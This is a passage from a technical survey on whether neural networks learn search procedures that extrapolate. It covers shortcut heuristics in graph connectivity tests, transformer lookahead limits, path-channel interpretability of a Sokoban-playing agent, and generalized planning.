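Here $K$ is the number of repetitions in training, $\delta$ measures the average error that remains after $3^K$ steps of spreading, and $\kappa$ is the average number of components beyond the first. If no error remained, $\gamma_*$ would be 1 and the network could run indefinitely without mixing up the components. Otherwise, training gives up some information about the graph to reduce the error. This loss does little harm at the training depth but grows with every repetition. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention and specially chosen initial weights, so it may not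 explain overthinking in other networks. It does show that a flawed network can extrapolate successfully for a while before the flaw makes it fail.

### How sampling and scoring decide whether a heuristic passes

The networks of Ye and colleagues could not accept graphs with more than 20 nodes, but the simple rules can be applied to graphs of any size. The following illustrative calculation is not from any of the papers. It starts with the same edge probability, 0.08, and increases only the number of nodes. The simplest rule answers "connected" for every pair of nodes without using the graph, so it gets a whole graph right exactly when the graph is connected.

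| Nodes | Average degree | Expected isolated nodes | Whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.1 | under 3% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 0.84 | 43% |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.03 | 97% |

The expected number of isolated nodes is $n(1-p)^{n-1}$, because an isolated node must lack an edge to each of the $n-1$ others. Adding nodes gives each node more possible neighbours, so isolated nodes almost disappear. At 100 nodes, they are nearly the only reason a graph might not be connected, and the chance that a graph has none is about $e^{-0.026}$, or 97%.

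So a rule that is nearly always wrong on 20-node graphs passes a strict test on 100-node graphs. The assumption that shortcuts fail on larger instances is false here, because almost all the larger graphs are the one kind the shortcut gets right. A trained neural network that scored 97% on these graphs might have learned connectivity, or just that large graphs with many edges are connected.

Lowering the edge probability as the graph grows avoids this. If the average degree stays at 3, about 5% of nodes in a large graph are isolated, 94% belong to one giant component, and the remaining 1% or so belong to small components. The rule that two nodes are connected if both have at least one neighbour is then wrong mainly for pairs where both nodes have neighbours but at least one is outside the giant component. These make up about $0.9502^2 - 0.9405^2$, or 1.8%, of all pairs.

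| Nodes | Pairs right | Whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | practically none |

The rule's accuracy on pairs hardly changes with graph size, so someone who measured only pair accuracy might conclude that a network using the rule had learned an algorithm. Its accuracy on whole graphs falls sharply as graphs grow, because a single small component is enough to make an answer wrong. The expected number of small components, not counting isolated nodes, is about $0.0044n$, or 0.4 at 100 nodes, 4 at 1,000 and 44 at 10,000.

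Scoring whole graphs can also fail a network that has learned the right procedure but has too few layers. The diameter of these graphs grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and the leading terms of a formula in *The diameter of sparse random graphs* (2008) give about 14 at 1,000 nodes. A two-layer network that computed matrix powers perfectly up to distance 9 would therefore miss some pairs in most graphs of that size and score close to zero, like the degree rule. Reporting missed and false connections separately would distinguish the two, since the network would miss connections between distant nodes, while the degree rule would connect separate components.

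Accuracy also depends on how the test pairs are chosen. At an average degree of 3, about 88% of pairs are connected, so always answering "connected" gets 88% of random pairs right. If the test contains equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs, that accuracy falls to 50%. The degree rule falls only from 98% to 92%, because most unconnected pairs include an isolated node. To detect the rule, a test needs unconnected pairs in which both nodes have neighbours, because the rule gets all of those wrong.

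Language models have shown a similar weakness. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell from a written description of a graph if two nodes were connected, using equal numbers of connected and unconnected pairs. The main model tested, from the GPT-3 family, got about 85% right when given a few solved examples. On special sets of chains and cliques, performance dropped by more than 40%. The researchers suspected that the models partly relied on how often the description mentioned each node, which in a list of edges equals the node's degree.

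A network can also get the right answer from a shortcut that always works on one family of graphs. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each transformer on pairs of nodes from one fixed directed graph, without giving it the edges. Unlike in Ye and colleagues' set-up, the network had to infer the missing pairs from that same graph. The networks did well on low-dimensional grids whose edges all point towards higher coordinates. In such a grid, a path exists exactly when none of the goal's coordinates is lower than the start's, so a network that had learned the coordinates could answer by comparing them, without following any edges. Success on grids alone would therefore be weak evidence that a network can follow a path. The networks struggled when the graph consisted of many separate chains, where no such comparison is available.

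## Graph search with a measured lookahead

A transformer can systematically combine paths through a graph and still fail on instances slightly harder than those it was trained on. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to choose the first move on a route through a directed graph, which has one-way edges. After training on graphs that required up to 12 steps of lookahead, the transformer was 96% accurate at 14 steps but hardly better than guessing at 17. The harder graphs were no larger than the training graphs, and the researchers found signs that the transformer still combined paths in the same way on most of them.

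### Lookahead on a small graph

Let $P$ be the route from the start to the goal, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the routes that leave the start and share no other node with $P$. If $|P|$ is the number of edges in a route, the lookahead is

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

In this graph, the start is a and the goal is e:

```
      b → c → d → e
    ↗
  a
    ↘
      f → g → h
```

The route to the goal has four edges and the lower branch has three, so the lookahead is 3. A solver that explores three steps in every direction finds that the lower branch ends at h, so the first move must be b, even though the solver has not yet reached e.

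Without the lower branch, the goal would still be four steps away, but there would be only one possible first move. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the first move. A chain of any length has a lookahead of 1.

### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. Their "naive" method puts up to 41 nodes in order and gives each one up to four parents among the earlier nodes. It then picks a start and a goal at random. These graphs nearly always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 are extremely unlikely.

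A large lookahead requires two long branches that leave the same node and stay apart, whereas random edges tend to create short routes. Rameshkumar and colleagues use a formula for the average distance between nodes in a random graph with $N$ nodes and edge probability $p$:

$$\frac{\ln N - 0.577}{\ln (pN)} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The lookahead can't exceed the length of the route, so the average lookahead can't exceed the average route length. For the "hard" connectivity problems in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which have at least 26 nodes and an edge probability of at least 0.3, this limit is about 1.8. Those problems are hard only in that their graphs are large.

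The "star" method places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one. The "balanced" method builds a graph for a chosen lookahead $L$:

1. Make a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add other branches to the start, each with $L$ or $L+1$ edges.
3. Add a chain that leads into the start.
4. Add more nodes with random connections, favouring nodes that already have many edges, without creating cycles.
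5. Shuffle the node numbers.

After the second step, every node has exactly one incoming edge except the start, which has none, so a network could use this pattern to identify the start. The third and fourth steps remove the pattern. The wrong branches are also at least as long as the right one, so a network can't rule them out early for being short. Balanced training sets contain every lookahead up to 20 equally often. The maximum is 20 because two branches of 20 edges and a start use all 41 nodes.

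### Accuracy at each lookahead

The researchers trained a separate network on each kind of graph, with 883 million examples. They also trained one on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which each network chose a correct first move. Each numbered column gives results for balanced graphs with that lookahead.

| Trained on | Naive | Star | 5 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
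|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 67 | 53 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs is nearly perfect on new naive graphs and close to guessing at a lookahead of 5. Its score then rises with lookahead, but this doesn't show that it is better at harder graphs, because guessing also gets easier. Longer branches take up more nodes, so fewer of them fit in a graph. A guess is right roughly a quarter of the time at lookahead 5 and half the time at lookahead 20.

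Saparov and colleagues conclude that the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 generalizes to 13 and 14 but no further, although its accuracy declines gradually beyond 14. If the network solves a share $s$ of the graphs and guesses at random between two branches on the rest, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/2$. By that estimate, it solves about 68% of graphs at lookahead 15, 34% at 16 and 6% at 17.

This test varies difficulty while holding size fixed. A balanced graph with a lookahead of 10 and four branches has 41 nodes, so the training set included graphs as large as any in the test.

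### Tracing how the network reaches an answer

The researchers wanted to identify the network's procedure without having to guess it first. For each graph, they did the following:

1. Run the network and record its attention weights.
2. In the last layer, set each weight that feeds the answer to zero, or raise it to the largest value in its row. Keep the weight if either change clearly lowers the score of the network's original answer.
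3. Repeat this in the earlier layers, keeping weights that affect either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each weight kept, replace a node number with an unused one, or blank out a position, to find out which parts of the input the weight depends on.
5. Starting from the first layer, track which information has reached each token. Keep only the copying operations that this information can explain and that contribute to the answer.

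The resulting diagrams fit a procedure that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each token that represents a node stores a set of nodes reachable from it. In every layer, the token finds another node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. In the small graph above, three of the sets could grow like this:

| After layer | Reachable from b | Reachable from d | Reachable from f |
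|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | e | g |
| 2 | c, d | e | g, h |
| 3 | c, d, e | e | g, h |

In layer 2, b copies what c has stored. In layer 3, it copies what d has stored, which includes the goal, e. The network can then choose b over f because only b's set contains e.

On a longer route, two sets of equal reach can combine into one that reaches twice as far, so sets can extend 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps after layers one to six. The simplified network of Ye and colleagues triples its reach with each layer, so its reach also grows exponentially with depth.

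The procedure also works backwards, with each token storing the nodes from which it can be reached. The network trained on lookaheads up to 20 seems to do this. On 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, nodes on the route mostly copied from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2. This distance grew to two steps in layer 3 and four in layer 4, as doubling would predict. The pattern was less clear in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, where some layers appeared to work backwards and others forwards.

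### How much path merging explains

The researchers analysed the networks trained on naive graphs and on both balanced sets, with an untrained network as a control. They used 100 naive graphs and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted a graph as explained if information about every node on the route passed through an unbroken series of merges to the token that gives the answer.

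Path merging explained 92% to 99% of the balanced graphs at each lookahead for the network trained on lookaheads up to 20. For the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, it explained 95% at lookahead 15, 87% at 17 and 84% at 19. It explained at most 5% for the untrained network, so the method does not find merging in every network.

At lookahead 17, the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 gets 47% of graphs wrong, but only 13% of graphs lack a path-merging explanation. If the two samples are comparable, the path-merging procedure was present in at least about 70% of the graphs the network got wrong.

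However, meeting this criterion is fairly weak evidence that the procedure worked. At lookahead 5, the network trained on naive graphs met it on 88% of graphs but answered only 26% correctly. Information about the whole route can evidently reach the final token without leading to the right choice. Perhaps the token receives some nodes near the start and others near the goal, but nothing that links them.

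The percentages are also shares of graphs, not of the network's computation. The analysis discards operations that don't fit the procedure, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

### Why the network stops extrapolating

The evidence is strongly against the most obvious explanation, a lack of layers. Path merging can reach 32 steps in six layers, or 16 if the last layer only reads off the answer, and either is enough for a lookahead of 15. More directly, the network trained on lookaheads up to 20 also has six layers and is 99% accurate at 15.

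Unfamiliar positions are very unlikely to be the cause. The network receives absolute positions, which often cause trouble on longer inputs, but these inputs are no longer than those in training. Every graph has to fit into 128 tokens, and the edges appear in random order, so an edge on the route can be almost anywhere in the list. The network trained up to 20 also uses the same positional inputs without difficulty.

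Positions did matter in another of the researchers' experiments, in which the input included a list of visited nodes and the network sometimes had to return to a much earlier one. Accuracy was 100% when it didn't have to go back, but 15% when it had to go back a distance of 15. Inserting padding at random places in the training lists raised that 15% to 87%. The lookahead task has no such list. The researchers tried rotary encodings only when studying larger graphs, so a different encoding might still have moved the limit somewhat beyond 14.

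The best explanation is that training fitted the weights to the distances in the training graphs. Saparov and colleagues point out that the network had more layers than it needed, so it did not need to merge the largest available sets. Suppose its reach grows through 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 14 steps. That covers every lookahead up to 12, so extending the reach to 15 would not have reduced the training error.

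The measurements support this only in part. At lookahead 15, about 79% of merges used the largest available sets in the network trained up to 12, compared with 82% in the network trained up to 20. At lookahead 19, the figures were 78% and 86%. Neither network merges as efficiently as it could, but only one fails, so the share of efficient merges can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more which merges fall short. The researchers did not measure how far the stored sets extended or try to repair them. Doing so could settle the question.

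Other networks have similar limits. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a transformer with a fixed number of layers to decide whether one node could reach another at distances of 1 to 5. The transformer was 77% accurate at distance 6 and no better than chance from distance 8 onwards. A network that reused its layers could still solve the task at distance 8.

Reusing one layer may help because the network can't learn a separate rule for each stage. The looped transformer of Yang and colleagues extrapolated from graphs with a longest distance of 3 to graphs with a longest distance of 15, but only for a limited range of repetitions. Training with more repetitions widened that range in their experiments on random graphs. Their network was much simpler and received the graph as a matrix, so the comparison is only suggestive.

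The exact limit of 14 may also be partly due to chance. The paper reports one network for each training set, and in its experiments on larger graphs, results varied widely between random seeds.

### Larger graphs and written steps

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether transformers could learn the task on larger graphs when the training data covered every lookahead. They trained eight-layer networks with 14 seeds for each maximum graph size, up to about 50 nodes. As the maximum size increased, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution fell almost to zero. This result is not evidence about extrapolation, because the networks that fell short had not learned the training task.

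Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers trained networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters and found no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed to find the solution. Rotary encodings did not help either. The difficulty also remained when they changed the task from finding a route to finding a proof, by writing the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

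To test whether written intermediate steps make the task much easier, the researchers trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which lets a network try a branch and turn back. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. In another version, the network first selected a visited node that still had an unexplored child, and then named an unexplored child of that node. On large graphs, it was good at selecting the node but poor at naming the child.

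The paper suggests that future transformers will not learn to search robustly through standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from networks with at most 60 million parameters, and the paper acknowledges that much larger ones might behave differently. Rameshkumar and colleagues used graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 to test large language models trained to reason in writing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96% on the hard problems of Wang and colleagues, where the average lookahead is below 2. Both models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the lookahead was large enough. They date from early 2025, so newer models may well handle larger lookaheads.

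The same models also failed on sufficiently long chains without branches, where they only had to follow one edge after another. A failure at a large lookahead could therefore come from trouble with long sequences of steps, even in a model that compares branches correctly.

### How depth extends lookahead

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search with written steps on any directed graph, using one attention head to move to an unvisited child and another to turn back. A single layer can do it in principle, but on graphs with many edges its size, measured as heads times width times numerical precision, must grow with the square of the number of nodes. With two layers, the size only has to grow slightly faster than the number of nodes.

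More layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. For $k \geq 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a transformer with a lookahead of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

This gives a lookahead of 2 steps with three layers, 3 with four, 5 with five and 9 with six. If an unvisited child lies on a short enough route to the goal, the network moves there. Otherwise it continues with depth-first search, so a short lookahead may add moves but doesn't prevent it from finding the goal. In the task of Saparov and colleagues, by contrast, the network has only one chance to choose the right branch.

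The formula describes what one construction can do and is not an upper limit. The six-layer network trained on balanced graphs handled lookaheads of 20, more than twice the 9 steps the construction guarantees. Some of the construction's layers do other work, such as preparing the list of visited nodes.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the two-layer solution. They fixed the first layer, trained part of the second on relabelled copies of a single graph, and showed that the error approaches zero on all directed graphs with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually made the right move in all 64,325 test situations. The network generalized well to new structures, but it wasn't tested on graphs with more nodes. The proof also doesn't cover the deeper networks, so it is still unclear when training would produce the longer lookahead.

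The theory and the earlier experiments together suggest that the main obstacle is learning. A two-layer transformer can represent the step of naming an unvisited child, but Saparov and colleagues' four-layer networks had trouble learning it on large graphs.

### Failing the test without lacking search

Whether path merging counts as search depends on the definition. The network evaluates every branch and picks a first move that leads to the goal, which is closer to search than dead-end filling. But it stores sets of reachable nodes instead of complete routes, so it may not meet the stricter definition Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban. That definition requires comparing partial or complete plans.

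A network can fail an extrapolation test and still be searching under either definition. For example, a program that runs an ordinary breadth-first search for 14 steps and then guesses is clearly searching, but it would do no better than chance on graphs where both branches are much longer than 14 steps. A network can have a similar limit because of its number of layers or because its training never required it to search further.

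The score at lookahead 17 alone doesn't show whether a network learned to look far ahead. The network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 scored 53%, and the one trained on naive graphs scored 52%. At lookahead 12, however, the network trained on balanced graphs was right on practically every graph, while the one trained on naive graphs was right on only 40%.

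## Sokoban levels larger than the training grid

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. Researchers have tested one Sokoban-playing network on levels up to nearly four times the area of its training levels. They have also worked out much of how it chooses its moves, so they can check conclusions drawn from its test scores against what happens inside the network.

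In the small level below, # is a wall, @ is the agent, $ is a box and the dot is a target:

```
#######
#     #
# @$. #
#     #
#######
```

The agent pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull one. Pushing this box to the right solves the level. If the agent instead pushes the box up from below, the box ends up against the top wall. To push it back down, the agent would have to stand inside the wall, so this one push makes the level unsolvable. With several boxes, the order also matters, because one box can block another's only route.

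### An agent without a planning module

Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels of 10 × 10 squares, each with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves 8 × 8 squares to play on. The network has three convolutional layers, each with its own memory, and runs all three layers three times before every move. It keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue earlier computation.

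The network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels and putting boxes on targets, and a small penalty for each move. It had no component for simulating moves or building a tree of possibilities, though some of the networks Guez and colleagues compared it with had a structure designed for planning. The table shows how many new levels, of the same kind as the training levels, each network solved after a billion training moves.

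| Network | Structure designed for planning | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent convolutional agent | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feed-forward network | None | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures with a learned model | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid layout | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a small tree of future states | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | Imitates a standard planning calculation | 56% |

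I2A scored 90% in its original publication, still well below 99%, though under somewhat different training conditions. The comparison is good evidence that a network can play Sokoban well without a built-in planner. It is weaker evidence that the recurrent agent plans, since the feed-forward ResNet came within three percentage points of it.

### More boxes and harder levels

Guez and colleagues looked for three behavioural signs of planning, one of which was generalization. They tested it both on new levels like those in training and on levels outside the training distribution. When they increased the number of boxes from four to seven on the same 10 × 10 grid, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5%. The performance of a smaller version, with one layer that ran once per move, fell by 18.5%. I2A's performance had fallen by 34% in an earlier test of the same kind.

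They also filtered levels to make two harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a small network of the same family failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains levels that a larger network of that family, trained on both easy and medium levels, failed to solve in ten attempts. A version of the agent with nine separate layers, trained directly on medium levels, solved about 95% of new medium levels and 80% of hard ones.

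Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the three-layer agent only on the original, unfiltered levels. It solved 99% of new unfiltered levels, 77% of medium levels and 43% of hard ones. Their ResNet solved 98%, 59% and 26%, so the gap between the two designs was much larger on medium and hard levels than on unfiltered ones.

The agent also improved with extra thinking steps, during which it computes while the game stands still. Six extra steps raised its score from 77% to 81% on medium levels and from 43% to 50% on hard ones. Guez and colleagues had found a similar gain on medium levels, but no gain for an LSTM without a grid layout. They concluded that the agent had probably learned a game-specific algorithm for approximate planning.

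These tests use harder levels on a grid of the same size, where a level counts as hard if networks of the same family failed to solve it. Those networks may have failed because the level requires a long plan or because it contains an arrangement that was rare in training. As with the chess ratings, it is impossible to tell these causes apart from the scores alone.

### An output layer for one grid size

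Neither copy of the agent can run on a larger level without modification, because its output layer has a fixed number of inputs. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the last convolutional layer produces 32 numbers for each square, or 3,200 for the whole grid. The output layer connects each of these numbers to 256 units, which takes 3,200 × 256 = 819,200 weights, nearly two thirds of the network's 1.29 million parameters. A 20 × 20 level would produce 12,800 numbers, and the output layer would have no trained weights for three quarters of them.

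As with the Sudoku networks that had no way to receive the symbol 10, this says nothing about whether the agent's procedure depends on size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore removed the output layer and replaced it with probes, which are simple linear readers of the network's internal state. For each square $i$ and each direction $a$, a probe computes a score $p_a(i)$ for whether the agent's next move will be in that direction. The researchers combined these scores over the grid as

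$$s_a = 1.21\,\operatorname{mean}_i p_a(i) - 0.06\,\max_i p_a(i) + 0.21\,f_a + b_a,$$

where $f_a$ is the share of squares with a positive score and $b_a$ is a constant for each direction. They fitted the three weights and four constants to imitate the original output layer on 3,000 levels of the training size. Nothing in the formula depends on the number of squares, so it works on any grid. They did not retrain the convolutional layers.

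The replacement has only 135 parameters and was less accurate than the layer it replaced. It predicted the agent's next move correctly 83% of the time on the levels used for fitting and 77.9% of the time on new medium levels.

Two other parts of the network could still have caused trouble on larger grids, because both can take unfamiliar patterns or values when the grid grows. One is an extra input that marks the edge of the picture. The other is the set of averages and maximum values over the whole grid that each layer receives, which help information travel quickly.

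### Results on larger levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the modified network on levels from 23 public collections, with a limit of 1,000 moves instead of the usual 120. It solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) with both sides longer than 10 squares, 38 of 203 (19%) with one side longer than 10, and 221 of 486 (45%) that fit within the original 10 × 10 limit. The largest solved levels measured 18 × 21 and 14 × 27, or 378 squares each, almost four times as many as a training level. Some solved levels also had more than four boxes.

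The original agent solved 99% of new levels from its own training generator, while the agent with the replacement output layer solved 45% of the small levels, so the success rate fell by more than half without any increase in size. The small levels came from different sources, and the replacement layer made mistakes. Both changes also affect the larger levels, so size alone doesn't explain the 13% score.

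The table gives the researchers' breakdown of the results by collection, counting only levels with both sides longer than 10. Its totals differ slightly from the overall figures. The numbers solved are for the network without extra thinking steps, but the largest levels include those it solved with extra steps.

| Collection | Levels | Solved | Largest solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Sokoban | 51 | 24 | 16 × 19 |
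| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 40 | 18 | 14 × 27 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 19 | 14 | 18 × 21 |
| 15 other collections | 370 | 3 | 14 × 24 |

Of the 59 solved levels, 56 come from three collections whose names suggest they are for beginners. In the other collections, the network solved fewer than 1% of the large levels. Within those three collections, it solved 85% of the levels with at least one side of 10 squares or less, and 51% of the larger ones. This comparison keeps the source of the levels roughly constant, so it is probably a better guide to the effect of size than the drop from 45% to 13%. But the larger levels in these collections may also have more boxes or longer solutions.

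Extra thinking steps helped only a little. For most collections, two to four steps gave some benefit and more gave none. One level, however, required 128 extra steps. The network solved another with up to 16 extra steps but failed it with 32 or more, much as the early maze networks could lose a correct answer by running for too long.

### Zig-zag levels

Taufeeque and colleagues also built a family of $n \times n$ levels that are long but straightforward. The agent has to move boxes from the left side to targets on the right through vertical lanes, going up one and down the next. The network solved all of these levels up to 15 × 15, which has five lanes, and none from 16 × 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it was given. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

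The same network solved levels of 18 × 21, so grid size cannot explain its failures on the zig-zags. The zig-zags require longer routes to a target than most levels do. Testing only on zig-zags would have suggested that the procedure stops working just above the training size, while testing only on beginners' levels would have suggested that it extends quite well.

### A plan that drives the moves

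The evidence from inside the network is much more direct. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box will next leave it. Together, these predictions describe the routes of all the boxes. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

To test whether the agent uses this information, researchers edited the network's internal state to change the probe's prediction. When they chose one new direction for a box, the box followed it in 49% of cases. Edits that would have left a box stuck often failed. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

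The plan also improves as the network runs. Before its first push, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carries a small penalty. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles, so the agent seems to walk most of them to gain time to plan. In levels that it solved only with extra thinking, the agent would have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without the extra thinking.

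Taufeeque and colleagues had three reasons for their low-confidence conclusion in 2024 that the network does no explicit search:

- The probe sometimes showed one route and later a different one, but they found no sign of several plans held at the same time or of a mechanism for comparing them.
- They could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward from its internal state, but could not find separate estimates for separate plans.
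- The number of thinking steps that a level required did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm.

The comparison with A\* is the weakest of the three because, as the researchers acknowledged, different levels could be hard for a different search method. The other two are null results, so low confidence was appropriate.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar probes on a separately trained agent and reached a different view. In their examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. When a short route was blocked, the agent replaced it with a longer one. They compared this to parallel bidirectional search, in which a solver works from both ends until the two sides meet. They also edited the agent's internal state to make it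 push a box along a longer route than it would have chosen. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 4% for random edits of similar strength.

The interventions confirm that the plan affects the agent's behaviour, but the evidence that the agent searches is a set of examples. When a planned route changes after meeting an obstacle, the agent could be comparing alternatives or repairing a single plan.

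### Path channels

To settle this, researchers needed to know how the weights produce the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's 96 channels in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each channel is a grid of numbers with one entry per square. The researchers found that 59 channels hold parts of routes. For example, a high value in a "box-right" channel means a box on that square will later move right.

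Suppose a box is in the top left corner of an open 4 × 4 area and the target is in the bottom right. Two equally short routes then appear in the channels:

```
box-right channel       box-down channel

  R R R .                 D . . D
  . . . .                 D . . D
  . . . .                 D . . D
  R R R .                 . . . .
```

One route goes right along the top row and then down. The other goes down the left column and then right. On the box's own square, both channels are active. The network builds such routes and chooses between them roughly as follows:

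1. Filters that read the picture start short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Filters for continuing straight have larger weights than filters for turning, so a piece usually turns only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the extension.
4. If a piece runs into a dead end, the same filters carry negative values back along it. This weakens the piece and lets another branch grow.
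5. Where channels for different directions are active on one square, they suppress each other until the strongest wins.

The network also has separate channels for moves further in the future. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, it can store the later move in those channels without disturbing the earlier one.

The researchers tested these steps by intervening on the network. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. Setting the weights between the two directions to zero kept both routes active. In a 20 × 20 level, a route extending backward from the target ran into a wall, faded back to the last fork and continued along the other branch. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They also found the same kinds of channels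 and filters in networks trained from other random seeds.

### Whether this is search

The path-channel account considerably weakens the 2024 conclusion. The network holds several partial routes at once and selects among them, while dead-end filling does neither. Both abilities were among the things researchers had looked for in the earlier work and not found.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates where each route leads. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a route's signal works like an estimate of the route's value, because obstacles lower it and the network takes the route with the strongest signal. But the signal does not measure length, and the network usually takes short routes only because they connect to the target first. When the researchers started the network with a long and a short route that each had two squares left to go, it took the longer one because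 that route's signal was stronger when it arrived.

Unlike an ordinary Sokoban solver, the network also has no single representation of the board after a series of moves. It plans a route for each box separately. This could explain why adding boxes reduced performance so little, since the same filters can handle either four or seven boxes. It could also explain a simple failure in the 2024 work, where the agent kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

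I would say the network searches over routes for individual boxes, if something as crude as a signal weakened by dead ends counts as evaluation. Anyone who thinks search requires comparing predicted outcomes for the whole board would probably disagree. The 2025 paper notes both the similarities to classical search and these differences, and it leaves some of the network unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another.

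### Why the zig-zags failed

The mechanism also explains why the network suddenly fails at 16 × 16. Each filter passes on a weaker signal than it receives, so a route fades as it grows, and the network can't extend it beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Extra thinking steps don't help because the signal fades with distance, not time.

The signal left after many squares depends heavily on the share kept at each one. In a simplified calculation, if each extension kept 80% of the signal, 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. If the weights were 20% larger, each extension would keep 96%, and 54% would be left. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that carry the internal state forward by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25. With stronger weights, it also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the wall and the fork.

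So the original network had a procedure that could solve the larger zig-zags, but its signals were too weak. Training rarely required stronger signals, because on an 8 × 8 playing area the agent can push a box at most six squares in a straight line, and long winding routes are uncommon. The transformer that failed at lookaheads above 14 may have had a similar weakness, but nobody tested this by repairing it.

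### Reading the scores with the mechanism known

The path-channel account also suggests that the replacement output layer did not give the network an unfair advantage. The network copies its next move into four channels, one for each direction, and spreads it over every square of the grid. Researchers could change the agent's move in 99.7% of cases by editing these channels. The output layer therefore has very little left to compute, and averaging over the grid is a sensible way to compute it at any grid size.

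The probes removed an obstacle but did none of the planning, unlike index hints in addition, which find the matching digits for the network. If anything, the probes hurt performance. The next move is plainly available in the network, so their accuracy of 77.9% suggests that they lost information that a better replacement for the output layer could have used. Many wrong moves only waste time, because the agent can walk back and continue with its plan, but a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The convolutional layers could therefore probably achieve more than the 13% scored on large levels. Running the original output layer on the 486 small levels would show how much of the loss came from the probes.

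Partial success on larger levels is expected once the filters are known, because they extend a route in the same way wherever it lies and so should work on any grid until the signal fades. The test also checks that nothing else in the network, such as the edge marker or the averages over the grid, stops the filters from working on a larger grid. It could not have settled the disagreement about search, because a network that extended one route per box, without ever holding an alternative, might have solved many of the same beginners' levels.

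The zig-zag levels were more informative than the overall score because they varied one thing at a time and the model failed on them at a definite point. The researchers therefore had a specific failure to explain, and could test their explanation by fixing that failure.

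## Policies that solve planning problems of any size without search

Some planning problems have a short rule that solves every instance, however large, without comparing any plans. A network that learned such a rule could pass any test on larger instances without searching. Finding these rules is one aim of generalized planning, the study of single solutions that work for a whole class of planning problems.

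A planning domain specifies what kinds of facts can be true and which actions change them. An instance adds a set of objects, a starting state and a goal. An ordinary planner usually returns a fixed list of actions for one instance. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) explains that a general policy instead chooses each action based on the current state and the goal. Such a policy can therefore run on instances with any number of objects.

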